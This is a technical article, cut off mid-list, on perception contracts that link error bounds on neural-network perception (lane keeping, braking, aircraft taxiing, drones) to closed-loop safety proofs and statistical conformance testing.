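# Perception contracts: linking guarantees on learned perception to the safety of the whole control loop

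## What a perception contract is

A perception contract specifies, for each true state of a vehicle or robot, which estimates its perception software may produce while the vehicle stays safe. Engineers write these contracts for machines that act on a neural network's reading of camera images, such as cars that keep their lane or follow the car ahead, and aircraft that land by sight. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers can't tell from its code how large its errors will be. Given a contract, one group can check whether the steering software keeps the vehicle safe under every error the contract allows, and another can test whether the network's errors stay within those limits.

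### A car that keeps its lane

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, worked with a simulated electric cart that drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. A camera photographs the road ten times a second. LaneNet, a neural network, finds the pixels that belong to lane markings, and ordinary code fits curves through them and redraws the curves as seen from above. This gives the cart's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane. A short formula, the Stanley controller, uses these to calculate a steering angle, ψ + arctan(K·d/v), where v is the speed and K is 0.45, and caps it at 0.61 radians, about 35 degrees. The cart moves, and the next picture shows the road from its new position.

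This cycle, in which perception informs control, control moves the vehicle and the movement changes what the camera captures next, is the *closed loop*. The *state*, x, consists of the true physical quantities that matter for safety, here position and heading. The *percept*, z, is the low-dimensional estimate that perception passes on, here the pair (d, ψ). In the notation of Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, h stands for perception (the camera and all the software up to the percept), g for the controller, f for the motion of the vehicle, and e for the environment, such as light, fog and road surface. One turn of the loop is then

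x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

An estimation error inside this loop changes where the cart goes, and the next picture is taken from there. A network's average error on a fixed set of photographs is therefore not enough to determine whether the cart stays in its lane.

LaneNet can't be proved correct because a proof needs a specification, and nobody can write one for it. Its input is an image of 512 by 256 pixels in three colours, nearly 400,000 numbers. No formula over those numbers picks out the images that contain a lane, let alone those that show a lane 40 centimetres to the left, on every road surface and in every light. But the safety requirement is simply that the cart must stay within 2 metres of the lane centre. A perception contract is derived by working backwards from that requirement, through the cart's motion and the steering formula, to a condition on the two numbers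 that perception supplies to the formula.

The step-by-step argument needs a stronger requirement. A cart one centimetre inside the line and pointing 40 degrees outward is still in its lane, but with the figures above it crosses the line on the next step even at full opposite steering. Engineers therefore look for an *invariant*, a set R of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. In one analysis, Hsieh and colleagues chose the states in which √(d² + ψ²) is at most 1.27, with d in metres and ψ in radians, and proved that a cart with perfect percepts stays in this set. They could then ask how far perception can deviate from perfect before the set is no longer invariant.

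### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of percepts. Two conditions connect it to the real system.

- *Conformance*: for every state x in R and every environment e in the stated range, h(x, e) lies in M(x). The outputs of the real perception module always fall inside the contract's sets.
- *Correctness*: for every state x in R and every percept z in M(x), f(x, g(z)) lies in R. Any percept inside the contract's sets keeps the closed loop inside the invariant.

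Together they imply safety, and the proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose the state x(t) is in R. By conformance, the percept z = h(x(t), e) is in M(x(t)).
2. By correctness, the next state x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(z)) is again in R.
3. So a vehicle that starts in R is in R at every later step, and R contains only safe states.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the needle 5 below the limit never speeds. This guarantee requires both the bound on the speedometer's error, which corresponds to conformance, and the driver's habit of leaving a margin, which corresponds to correctness.

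The proof makes no assumption about how perception errors at different steps are related. Correctness covers every percept in M(x) at every step, even if perception errs in the same direction fifty times in a row. The environment can also change between steps, for example in lighting, because conformance holds for each e in the range. The proof does require that the motion model f fit the real vehicle, that the vehicle start inside R, and that conditions stay within the range over which conformance holds.

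Either condition is trivial to meet alone. Any network conforms if M(x) contains every possible percept, but then the steering software must be safe for any percept, however wrong. If M(x) contains only the exact truth, correctness follows from the proof for perfect perception, but no real network conforms. A useful contract lies somewhere between, and there may be none if the network is too inaccurate or the controller too fragile.

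Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns f and g, for which equations and code exist. Conformance concerns h, and nobody has a mathematical description of every picture a camera may take, so researchers test it on labelled images, from which they usually also derive the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, 92.4 per cent of the sampled percepts lay inside the contract. All 30 test landings still met the safety requirement. This is possible because correctness and conformance together are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and a single bad percept often does no harm if good ones follow. The landings are therefore test evidence that the system is safe, while the proof of safety holds only if every percept conforms to the contract.

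Another limit is that M takes the true state as its input, which a car on the road does not know. Miao and colleagues therefore used an *inverse perception contract*, which maps each percept to a set that should contain the true state. Their controller then acted on the riskiest state in the set. They simulated 54 scenarios in which a car followed another. With uncorrected perception, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the correction made 33 of those safe. In the logs of the remaining 12, they found true states outside the sets, which is a failure of conformance.

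### How much error, and where

A perception contract can allow larger errors in some states than in others, unlike a speedometer's fixed tolerance of 5 miles per hour. Suppose the cart is exactly at the lane centre and points straight ahead. The worst possible percept produces full steering, which in one step moves the cart 16 centimetres sideways and turns it about 5 degrees. This raises √(d² + ψ²) from 0 to about 0.18, far below the limit of 1.27, so M(x) can contain every possible percept. If the cart is instead 1.25 metres from the centre, again pointing straight ahead, M(x) must exclude percepts that steer it outward by more than about 4 degrees, but errors that turn it too sharply towards the centre are still harmless. Even when the cart starts at the centre, the contract does not allow a run of wildly wrong percepts, because each step begins from a new state with its own, smaller set.

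How hard the contract is to meet depends on the invariant as much as on the cart's position. Hsieh and colleagues first tried a stricter invariant, under which √(d² + ψ²) must never grow. When the cart is centred and aligned with the lane, this quantity is already 0, so the contract allows only percepts that produce no steering. LaneNet's outputs almost never met this condition, which made the contract hardest to meet where the cart was safest. Under the limit of 1.27, the contract was hard to meet only where the cart was far from the centre and pointing away from it.

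Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* and relaxed their invariant so that the quantity could grow as long as it stayed under a threshold. They divided the cart's positions and headings into 40 regions and counted the regions where every training image led to an acceptable percept. For the same network, the count was 22 with the strict invariant and 30 with a threshold of 1.0. An engineer who finds that a network fails its contract should therefore look at the invariant before retraining the network.

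The perception error a contract can allow also depends on speed. In one image from Astorga and colleagues, the cart is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet finds only two lanes. The percept puts the cart in the left of these, so the controller keeps its heading when it should steer right. The invariant still holds after this mistake at low speed but not at higher speed. To be valid for a fast cart, a contract that ignores speed must exclude such percepts altogether, which is stricter than a slow cart needs.

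### Where the idea came from

Perception contracts rely on *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method for proving large programs correct piece by piece that predates its use on neural networks. One shows that a component behaves properly if another component meets some condition, then shows separately that the other component meets it, and concludes that the two behave properly together. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to an aircraft that taxis by camera, with the controller and the aircraft's motion on one side and the camera and network on the other. Using only the controller side, it computes the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, which rules out no more network behaviour than safety requires. The assumptions cover sequences of network outputs, so whether an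 estimate is acceptable can depend on earlier estimates. The method requires a model in which the aircraft has only finitely many possible states.

Hsieh and colleagues stated both conditions in 2022 for systems with continuous states, but called their rule an "approximate abstraction of perception". Astorga and colleagues introduced the term perception contract a year later and proved the safety theorem in a more general form. Usage still varies a little. Astorga and colleagues call a rule a contract if it meets correctness, whether or not a given network satisfies it. Li and colleagues and Miao and colleagues include both conditions in the definition. The proof is the same either way, but a network can be said to violate its contract only under Astorga and colleagues' definition.

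### Systems with memory

In most vehicles, a percept depends on past measurements as well as the current state and environment, which are all we have considered so far. A *filter* is an algorithm that combines successive measurements into one running estimate. The best known, the Kalman filter, predicts the present value from its last estimate and a model of the vehicle's motion, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement, by a fraction that depends on how large the designer expects the errors of each to be. Li and colleagues' second case, a drone that flies through a series of gates in a simulated laboratory, uses a filter that maintains many guesses about the drone's position, moves them forward according to the motion model, and keeps those that agree with the latest image. Its estimates may improve as a flight goes on, and sharp turns affect them, so two drones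 at the same point in the same light can receive different percepts if they arrived by different routes. The researchers dealt with this by sampling along the intended flight path. Their contract contained 72.4 per cent of the samples in one measurement and 93.6 per cent in another, taken from 20 simulated flights. The filter's memory may explain part of that difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the landing system, which has no filter, also scored differently on different samples.

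A *tracker* is a filter that also decides which detections belong to the same object and when an object is new or lost. Car following depends on these decisions. In one of the bad-weather scenes of Miao and colleagues, the detector missed the vehicle ahead entirely, so there was no distance estimate whose error could be measured. A tracker can bridge such a gap by carrying the vehicle forward from earlier frames. It can also go wrong in ways that a filter cannot. For example, it can attach a detection of one car to the history of another, which makes the percept jump.

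A *per-frame certificate* is a proof that a network's output on one input changes by no more than a stated amount under a stated set of input changes. For a lane network, it might prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1 per cent shifts the estimated offset by at most 10 centimetres. Such a proof covers a small neighbourhood of one image, and it bounds the change from the network's output on the original image, which may itself be wrong. If the original estimate was off by 15 centimetres, the total error is at most 25 centimetres. If M(x) contains every percept within 25 centimetres of the truth, that frame conforms to the contract under all these brightness changes. For a system without memory, such certificates can at least be compared with a contract directly, frame by frame.

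With a filter in between, the comparison no longer works as it stands, but it can be repaired in two ways. One is to count the filter as part of perception, as Miao and colleagues do. The percept that must lie in M(x) is then the filter's output, which depends on many past frames, and conformance has to hold for every history the closed loop can produce. The other is to count the filter as part of the controller. Conformance is again a condition on single frames, but the invariant must include the filter's internal estimate along with the vehicle's position and heading, and the error the system can tolerate in a frame depends on how earlier frames have affected that estimate. The theorem of Astorga and colleagues allows a controller with memory but assumes that perception is a function of one image, and they name contracts for sequences of frames as future work.

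Both repairs run into *error correlation across frames*, the tendency of an error in one frame to recur, or drift steadily, in later frames. A filter averages out errors that are sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. But a 10-centimetre error in the same direction in every frame passes through almost unchanged, and an error that grows by a centimetre per frame can look like real sideways motion. A certificate for each frame bounds the size of the error but not its direction, so the same certificates can hold for both harmless and harmful sequences of errors. Can per-frame certificates still establish conformance for a system with memory, and if not, what further evidence would?

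## Proofs of how much perception error a controller can tolerate

A car drives at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stopped car. Half a second passes between the moment its camera takes a picture and the moment its brakes bite, and the brakes then take 6 metres per second off its speed every second. It covers 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 43.3 metres to stop. At any speed v, the stopping distance in metres is

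s(v) = 0.5v + v²/12

The braking software uses estimates d̂ and v̂ of the true distance d and the true speed v. It brakes as soon as d̂ falls to s(v̂) plus a buffer of 5 metres. If the estimates are perfect, the car stops 5 metres short.

Now suppose that perception puts the speed at 19 metres per second. The computed stopping distance is then 39.6 metres, which is 3.75 metres too short, and braking starts that much later. This leaves 1.25 metres of the buffer, so perception may overestimate the distance by at most 1.25 metres. If it overestimates by 2 metres, the car hits the stopped car at 3 metres per second. For any pair of errors, the car stops in time if

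(d̂ − d) + (s(v) − s(v̂)) ≤ 5

This is a perception contract, and it follows from the braking rule and the car's motion alone. When the true distance is 43.3 metres, the contract's set contains every pair (d̂, v̂) that satisfies the inequality. When the stopped car is much further away, the set contains every possible percept, because the moving car still has time to brake. Errors in the opposite directions only make the car brake early, which is harmless here, but a contract that also had to prevent needless braking would limit them too.

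Neither error has a tolerance of its own. The table gives the largest safe overestimate of distance, in metres, for three speeds.

| Speed underestimated by | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 m/s | 3.94 | 3.10 | 2.27 |
| 1 m/s | 2.92 | 1.25 | none |

An engineer could simplify the contract to "distance within 1.25 metres and speed within 1 metre per second". At 20 metres per second this rule is safe, but it rejects a safe system that measures speed exactly but misjudges distance by 3 metres. At 30 metres per second the rule is unsafe, because a speed error of 1 metre per second alone uses 5.4 metres of the margin.

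The inequality doesn't assume that the two errors are independent, and they often aren't. If a filter works out the speed from successive distances, an overestimate of distance that grows by 1 metre every second also makes the speed estimate 1 metre per second too low. The contract covers this case because it adds the worst-case values of both errors. However, the contract depends on the figures for the car. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 60 metres to stop, so a 5-metre buffer on top of 43.3 is too small even with perfect perception.

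### Errors that depend on where the vehicle goes

The braking contract takes the size of the errors as given, but the size of a learned network's errors depends on where the vehicle is. Networks tend to be most accurate near the places where engineers collected the training images. An error can push the vehicle away from those places, and the next error may then be larger and push it further. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which this process stays bounded, for vehicles whose motion follows known linear equations.

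Their proof combines two inequalities. The first bounds the error near the training data. Suppose the error is at most E₀ at the training positions and changes by at most S for each metre of distance from them, out to some radius r. Then

error ≤ E₀ + S × deviation

where the deviation is the distance from the nearest training position. The second inequality bounds the effect of the error on the vehicle:

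deviation ≤ a + G × (largest error)

Here a is the deviation the vehicle would have with perfect perception. G is the controller's sensitivity, the largest deviation that any sequence of errors of size 1 or less can cause. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

deviation ≤ (a + G × E₀) / (1 − G × S)

For example, if E₀ is 0.1 metres, S is 0.2, a is 0.3 metres and G is 2, the vehicle stays within 0.83 metres of the training positions and the error never exceeds 0.27 metres. If S is 0.5 instead, the denominator is zero and there is no bound, because each error can cause a deviation that adds an equally large new error to the existing one. The theorem also requires the deviation to stay below r, because the slope bound S holds only within that distance.

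G covers every sequence of bounded errors, including the same error in every frame, so the proof doesn't need to assume that errors in different frames are independent. Engineers can compute G from the equations of motion and the controller. They can reduce it by making the controller react less to each measurement, but the system then follows the route less closely. E₀ is the largest error on the training data.

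S is the hardest to estimate. Dean and colleagues proposed taking many extra samples around each training position, recording the steepest change in error between a sample and that position, and adding a margin for the gaps between samples. The margin needed depends on how abruptly the error can change within a gap, which no finite number of samples can determine. If the network misreads a shadow that falls between two sampled positions, the estimate of S may be too low, in which case the guarantee fails.

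The team tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with images from a dashboard camera and a simplified vehicle that the controller could accelerate along two axes. One perception system was a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image against about 200 reference images. Controllers with a limit on G kept the vehicle close to the training route. Two standard designs that ignore how errors change with position, one of them built on a Kalman filter, drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed.

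### Why average accuracy is not enough

A network's developers usually report its average error on a test set, but a system can fail even when the average error over its whole operating range is zero. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) constructs such a case. The state is a single number that grows at every step without control, like the tilt of a falling broom. Perception is exact everywhere in the range except at one point, where it returns 0, and the route takes the system to that point. The wrong reading makes the controller omit a correction, and the next command carries the state to the edge of the range. From there on perception returns 0 every time, so the controller never corrects and the state grows without limit.

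A single point has no length, so the perception error there adds nothing to the average error. That error still matters because the controller's commands led the vehicle to that point. A closed-loop guarantee therefore needs an error bound that holds at every state the vehicle can reach.

Such bounds take a lot of data. Dean and Recht proved one for a simple learning method that estimates the position in a new image by averaging the known positions of similar training images. With T training images, the loss in control performance shrinks roughly in proportion to

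T^(−1/(p+4))

where p is the number of physical quantities that determine the image. Halving the loss takes 2^(p+4) times as many images. That is 32 times as many if only one quantity varies, such as the distance to a stopped car, and 1,024 times as many for an aircraft whose three coordinates and three angles all vary. The theorem treats the image as a function of these quantities alone, so changing light or weather would add further dimensions to sample. The bound holds with high probability over the random choice of training data, and when it holds, it covers every image from the sampled region.

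In their simulations, vehicles easily left that region. A drone with a downward camera collected 2,000 images while flying circles of 35 to 45 metres in radius. It then successfully followed a slightly flattened circle. On a flatter one, which dipped to 32 metres from the centre, the errors grew and the drone left the region. It never recovered, although perception briefly worked again. A simulated car failed even on a route inside the region where it had collected images, because those images didn't cover enough camera angles, a gap that a plot of their positions alone would not show.

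### A margin inside the controller

The braking software protects itself with a fixed buffer of 5 metres. A *control barrier function* generalises the buffer to other systems. It is a function B(x) of the state that is zero or positive exactly where the system is safe. For the approaching car, B could be the distance minus the stopping distance. The controller may let B shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

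rate of change of B ≥ −α(B)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When B reaches zero it can't fall further, so the safe set is an invariant. In practice, the software takes the command that an ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as this condition requires.

The condition needs the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replaced it with one that the controller can check using only its estimate x̂ and a bound ε on the estimation error:

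Ḃ(x̂, u) − ε × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ × |u|) ≥ −α(B(x̂))

Ḃ(x̂, u) is the rate at which B would change under the command u if x̂ were the true state. The constants bound how much the terms of the original condition can differ between two nearby states. L₁ applies to the motion without control, L₂ to α(B) and L₃ to the effect of the command. They convert an estimation error into lost margin, as the slope of s(v) does in the braking example, where s(v) changes by about 3.8 metres for each metre per second at a speed of 20 metres per second. The subtracted term includes the command because the command's effect depends on the true state, which is known only approximately, so a stronger command needs a larger margin.

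The researchers then turned the inequality round to find how much error the controller can tolerate. A safe command always exists if, for every safe state,

ε(x) < ½ × max( control effect / L₃ , spare margin without control / (L₁ + L₂) )

The controller can tolerate some error in states where its commands strongly affect B or where the system would stay safe without any command. In all other states, perception must be nearly exact. The bound ε(x) again defines a perception contract, whose set M(x) contains all estimates within ε(x) of the true state. The bound can also guide the collection of training images, since the network has to be most accurate where ε(x) is smallest.

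The team tried the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing platform. In one run, the measured pitch angle was always 0.2 too low (presumably in radians, which would be about 11 degrees). The Segway left its safe set under the ordinary barrier condition but stayed inside under the robust version. A constant error is the extreme case of correlated error, and the proof covers it because it assumes only a bound on the error's size.

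In a second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated position and pitch from a fixed camera. Again, only the robust version stayed safe. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the controller allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run.

Two steps in the software also weaken the theorem's guarantee. The researchers estimated the constants by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope in between. There may also be no command that satisfies the condition, so engineers often let the software violate it slightly, subject to a penalty, and the safety proof doesn't apply when that happens.

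### Planning when one image does not show the whole state

The barrier method requires that a single measurement determine the full state. A photograph can show where a car is but not how fast it is moving. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) removes the single-measurement requirement. Its network extracts only some quantities from each image, such as position and heading, and a filter, here called an observer, estimates the rest.

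The proof uses *contraction theory*, which studies systems whose trajectories draw closer together over time. It follows two gaps. The tracking gap separates the true state from the planned one, and the estimation gap separates it from the estimated one. Leaving out disturbances such as wind, the gaps obey

rate of change of tracking gap ≤ −λ₁ × tracking gap + L × estimation gap

rate of change of estimation gap ≤ −λ₂ × estimation gap + c

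where c grows with the perception error and the camera noise. The λ terms shrink the gaps, and the errors widen them. For the team's simulated car, λ₁ was 2.5, λ₂ was 0.6 and L was 3.28. If c stays at its maximum for the whole journey, the estimation gap levels off at c/0.6, and the tracking gap at no more than 3.28/2.5, or about 1.3, times the estimation gap. (Both are measured on scales that give position, heading and speed different weights.) The proof therefore tolerates an error that persists in the same direction.

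The result is a tube around the planned route that contains the true trajectory. A planning program builds the route piece by piece and keeps only pieces whose tube avoids all obstacles and stays where the network had training data, so the perception contract limits where the vehicle may go.

Chou and colleagues gave three ways to bound the perception error. The first is one bound for the whole training region, which a single spot with large error can inflate. The second takes the errors at nearby training points and adds a slope bound times the distance to those points. The third takes the worst training error inside the tube and adds a fixed buffer. All three use constants that the researchers estimated from samples with extreme value theory, which infers a likely maximum from the largest values observed. The guarantee is probabilistic because each estimate exceeds the true constant only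 with a probability that the user chooses, and that probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

In 150 simulated car journeys, the true and estimated states never left their tubes. With a planner that assumed perfect knowledge of the state, the car left its computed tube in 60 of the 150 journeys, and with a planner that ignored the limits of the training data, it did so in 90. A simulated robot arm showed that a plan can also improve perception. The arm had to determine the orientation of a rubber duck in its grip to within 0.1 radians. It succeeded in 100 of 100 trials by moving the duck to where the network was more accurate, compared with 7 when it held still.

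### Searching for the worst sequence of errors

All the proofs so far replace the real system with inequalities, which lose some accuracy at each step. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* instead computes the worst case numerically. It starts from the failure states, for example all positions off the runway, and works backwards in time. For every state on a grid and every instant, it finds the allowed error that drives the system hardest towards failure. This gives the set of all states from which at least one allowed sequence of errors leads to failure. Every state outside that set is safe for the period analysed.

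Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this to perception with their method, RoVer-CoRe. They took the controller as fixed, so only the perception error and any outside disturbance could vary. Each estimate equals the true state plus an error inside a box. The error may take any value in the box at any moment, and it may stay at the same extreme value throughout.

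Their first case was a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The team measured the network's errors on a test set, drew boxes that covered increasing shares of them, and ran the analysis for each box. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with boxes that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, so the proof does not cover about one test error in 300.

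The researchers then varied the two numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to distance and to heading. With a box that covered 99.7 per cent, the original controller failed and others passed. A controller that reacts too strongly to distance overcorrects when the estimate is wrong, and one that reacts too strongly to heading can let the aircraft drift off while the estimates show it aligned. An engineer can therefore sometimes meet a contract by retuning the controller, without changing the network.

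The second case was a lunar rover that estimates its position by comparing successive images. Its errors build up in the dark, so the team let the error bound grow by 10 centimetres for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights. The analysis gave the longest time that the lights could safely stay off in each state. The team also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. The simulations missed many states that the analysis had found unsafe, and more runs would hardly have helped, because the results had stopped changing after a tenth of them. The simulations probably missed these states because random errors partly cancel, while the errors in dangerous sequences push the same way for several seconds.

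The method's computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. The taxiing problem has three and needed a grid of about a million points, which a graphics processor handled in 2 seconds. With six variables at the same resolution, the grid would have a trillion points. Lin and colleagues suggest learning-based approximations for larger problems.

### Are worst-case bounds too cautious?

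The usual objection to all these proofs is that they are conservative. They fail to certify some systems that would be safe in practice, because they allow for errors that are always at their maximum and in the worst direction, which real errors rarely are. Chou and colleagues list this as a drawback of their own method. The conservatism has two sources, which need different remedies.

The calculation itself can make a proof too cautious. Lin and colleagues compared their method, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that encloses all possible states in a simple geometric shape and moves the shape forward in time. Each enclosure includes some states that the system can't reach, and the excess accumulates. On the same rover problem, with the same neural-network controller and error bounds, the set of states that NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's after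 half a second and 3.2 times as large after two and a half. The difference therefore came from the calculation, not from the perception errors. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while RoVer-CoRe took under half a minute on a graphics processor. The team designed the comparison themselves, on a small problem that suits grid-based methods like RoVer-CoRe, and set-based tools like NNV may do relatively better with more state variables.

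The other source is the worst-case assumption itself, and better calculation can't remove it. But Dean and colleagues showed in 2019 that for some systems this assumption doesn't make their condition, that G × S be less than 1, stricter than necessary. They described a class of systems for which, if the condition fails, some error function with slope S makes the system unstable. In one example, perception always understates how far the vehicle is off course, in proportion to the displacement. In this class, the most damaging sequence of bounded errors is the same error repeated in every frame.

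The result shows that some error function within the bound is dangerous, but the network at hand may have a different one. To justify a less cautious controller, an engineer therefore has to know more about the errors than their size, for instance that they change sign often. A camera mounted slightly askew, or a road surface that looks like a lane marking for a hundred metres, would violate that assumption, so ordinary faults can produce the worst case in these proofs.

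The effect of this caution depends on the system. In the braking example, the 5-metre buffer makes a car travelling at 20 metres per second brake a quarter of a second early, which few passengers would notice. With a barrier function, too large an error bound can leave the controller with no safe command. Lin and colleagues describe two successors from 2025 that address this problem. The first adds a term to the barrier condition that handles estimation errors without a bound fixed in advance, and the second adjusts that term during operation to make the controller less cautious. Lin and colleagues think engineers still lack a general way to construct a suitable barrier function, or to ensure that a safe command exists in every state.

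All the general methods depend most on the assumption that the perception error has a bound and that engineers know it. One bad image can double the bound, and every controller built on that bound then has to be more conservative in every state it covers. If the engineers leave the image out, as with the 0.32 per cent of taxiing errors outside the largest safe box, the controller can stay as it is, but the proof no longer covers that image. Collecting more test images doesn't guarantee a correct bound, because the largest error in the sample may still be smaller than the largest error in operation.

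## Contracts learned from labelled images and checked against the controller

If nobody knows a bound on a network's errors, engineers can start from the controller. They work out which percepts the vehicle can tolerate, then count how often the network's outputs are among them. A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed this approach in four studies between 2022 and 2025. The researchers checked correctness with solvers and verification tools, using the controller and the equations of motion. They tested conformance on samples of images from simulators and other rendering software, which are easy to label because the program that draws them already has the vehicle's exact position. None of the studies tested a real vehicle.

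### Building a contract cell by cell

Hsieh and colleagues built such a contract for the lane-keeping cart and its network, LaneNet. Each set M(x) is a disc of percepts, with a centre that depends on the network's typical output and a radius that depends on what the controller can tolerate. The method has five steps.

1. *Divide the states.* The team took offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees to either side, and cut this rectangle into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
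2. *Fit the centres.* In each cell they rendered images at random states, ran LaneNet on them, and used linear regression to predict the network's percept from the true one.
3. *Find the radius.* A solver searched for the percept nearest to the centre that would take the cart out of the invariant, and the team set the radius just below that distance.
4. *Check the code.* A verification tool tested the controller's C program against the finished contract.
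5. *Count.* The team rendered new images and measured the share of percepts that fell inside the discs.

Each disc is centred on a line fitted to the network's estimates because the network's errors are partly systematic. Suppose LaneNet's estimates average 0.80 metres where the true offset is 0.90, and 1.04 where it is 1.20. The fitted line is then 0.8 × true offset + 0.08, so the disc for a true offset of 1.00 metre is centred at 0.88. A disc centred on the true offset would need a radius 12 centimetres larger to cover the same percepts, and the controller might not tolerate a disc that large.

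The search in step 3 solves the following problem, where z* is the true percept in state x, and A and b are the regression coefficients:

r < smallest ‖z − (A·z* + b)‖, over all states x in the cell and all percepts z for which f(x, g(z)) lies outside R

The steering formula g and the motion equations f are constraints in the search. Each cell has a single radius, determined by the worst state in the cell. The commercial solver Gurobi returns an approximate minimum and a bound on its error, and the team subtracted that bound from the radius. If no percept can take the cart out of the invariant, the radius is infinite. The whole calculation took 4.5 minutes for 40 cells and 18 minutes for 160.

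Step 4 is necessary because the solver works with formulas, while the cart runs code that can differ from them. For instance, the steering formula divides by the speed, but the C program calls a library function that avoids division by zero. The team replaced perception with a function that may return any percept inside the contract. They then used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs for all permitted inputs, to confirm that the invariant holds for every such percept.

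### Counting the images that conform

At this point the contract is correct, but nothing yet shows that LaneNet satisfies it. Let p̂ be the share of N test images in a cell whose percepts lie inside the disc, and let p be the probability that a new image, drawn in the same way, does. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the probability that the share observed in N independent trials exceeds the true probability by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). Hsieh and colleagues used at least 300 images per cell and 90 per cent confidence, so δ is 0.1 and the margin is at most √(2.303/600), or 0.062. If 285 of 300 percepts are inside the disc, p is at least 0.95 − 0.062 = 0.888 with 90 per cent confidence.

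Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The inequality is also loose when p is close to 1. If all 300 percepts conform, it gives only p ≥ 0.938, while an exact calculation gives p ≥ 0.992, because a network with a lower p would pass 300 images in a row less than one time in ten. Showing that p is at least 0.9999 by the exact calculation takes about 23,000 images without a miss. At the cart's ten images a second, a network with p = 0.9999 would still miss once every 17 minutes on average.

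The 90 per cent confidence applies to each cell separately, so up to 16 of the 160 bounds may be wrong on average. For 90 per cent confidence that all 160 hold at once, δ has to be 160 times smaller, which increases the margin with 300 images per cell from 0.062 to 0.111.

### Where the lane contract fails

Hsieh and colleagues mapped p̂ for each cell, with darker green for higher values. In the finest map, p̂ exceeds 90 per cent in several cells. Finer cells have higher p̂ because a straight line fits the network's outputs more closely over a short interval, and because one bad state limits the radius over a smaller area. p̂ also rises when the test images show only two-lane roads instead of roads with two, four and six lanes, since the percepts then vary less.

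All the maps made with the strict invariant, under which √(d² + ψ²) must never grow, have a white patch around the lane centre. A cart that is 2 centimetres left of the centre and points straight ahead has to steer slightly right or not at all to keep this quantity from growing. A heading estimate that is wrong by a fifth of a degree in the harmful direction is enough to make it steer left. The disc therefore has a radius of nearly zero there, which no camera-based estimate can satisfy. Even a small bias in the regression line makes the centre of the disc a harmful percept, so the contract's set is empty and p̂ is zero by definition.

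The team repeated the analysis with invariants based on two other measures of how far the cart is off course, and the results support this explanation. With the offset alone, which is zero whenever the cart is on the centre line, the white area becomes a band along that line. With a measure that combines offset and heading so that they can cancel, it becomes a diagonal band where they do. The white areas move with the measure while the network stays the same, so the invariant causes them. When the team kept the original measure but capped it at 1.27, only the white corners remained, where the cart is far to one side and points further outward.

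The second system is a farm robot that drives between two rows of maize 76 centimetres apart. It uses a different network and controller, and its images cover five kinds of field, from seedlings to grown plants. The maps show that its contract, too, is hardest to meet where the tracking error is already zero and in the dangerous corners.

### Contracts with irregular shapes

A disc is a poor fit for the set of percepts that a controller tolerates, because it treats errors that steer the cart outward the same as those that steer it inward, which are mostly harmless. Astorga and colleagues therefore use a program to learn the contract's shape as a decision tree that tests a few inequalities in turn.

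The program Perceptor starts from pairs that consist of a true percept and the network's estimate of it. A solver labels each pair harmless or harmful, depending on whether the controller, acting on the estimate, keeps the invariant. A learning algorithm then builds a tree that sorts all these pairs correctly. The solver looks for a counterexample, a pair that the tree accepts but that leads the controller to break the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds it to the harmful pairs and builds a new tree. When the solver finds no more, the tree is the contract. For the cart at constant speed with an invariant threshold of 1.0, this took an average of about six rounds and 72 seconds per region in regions where every training percept was harmless.

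One of the learned contracts covers carts that are 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the centre and point back towards it by 0.10 to 0.16 radians. Let a be the error in the estimated offset (in metres) and b the error in the estimated heading (in radians), both positive if they make the cart steer further left. The contract amounts to three rules:

- if a + b is below 0.163, accept the percept when b is below 0.132;
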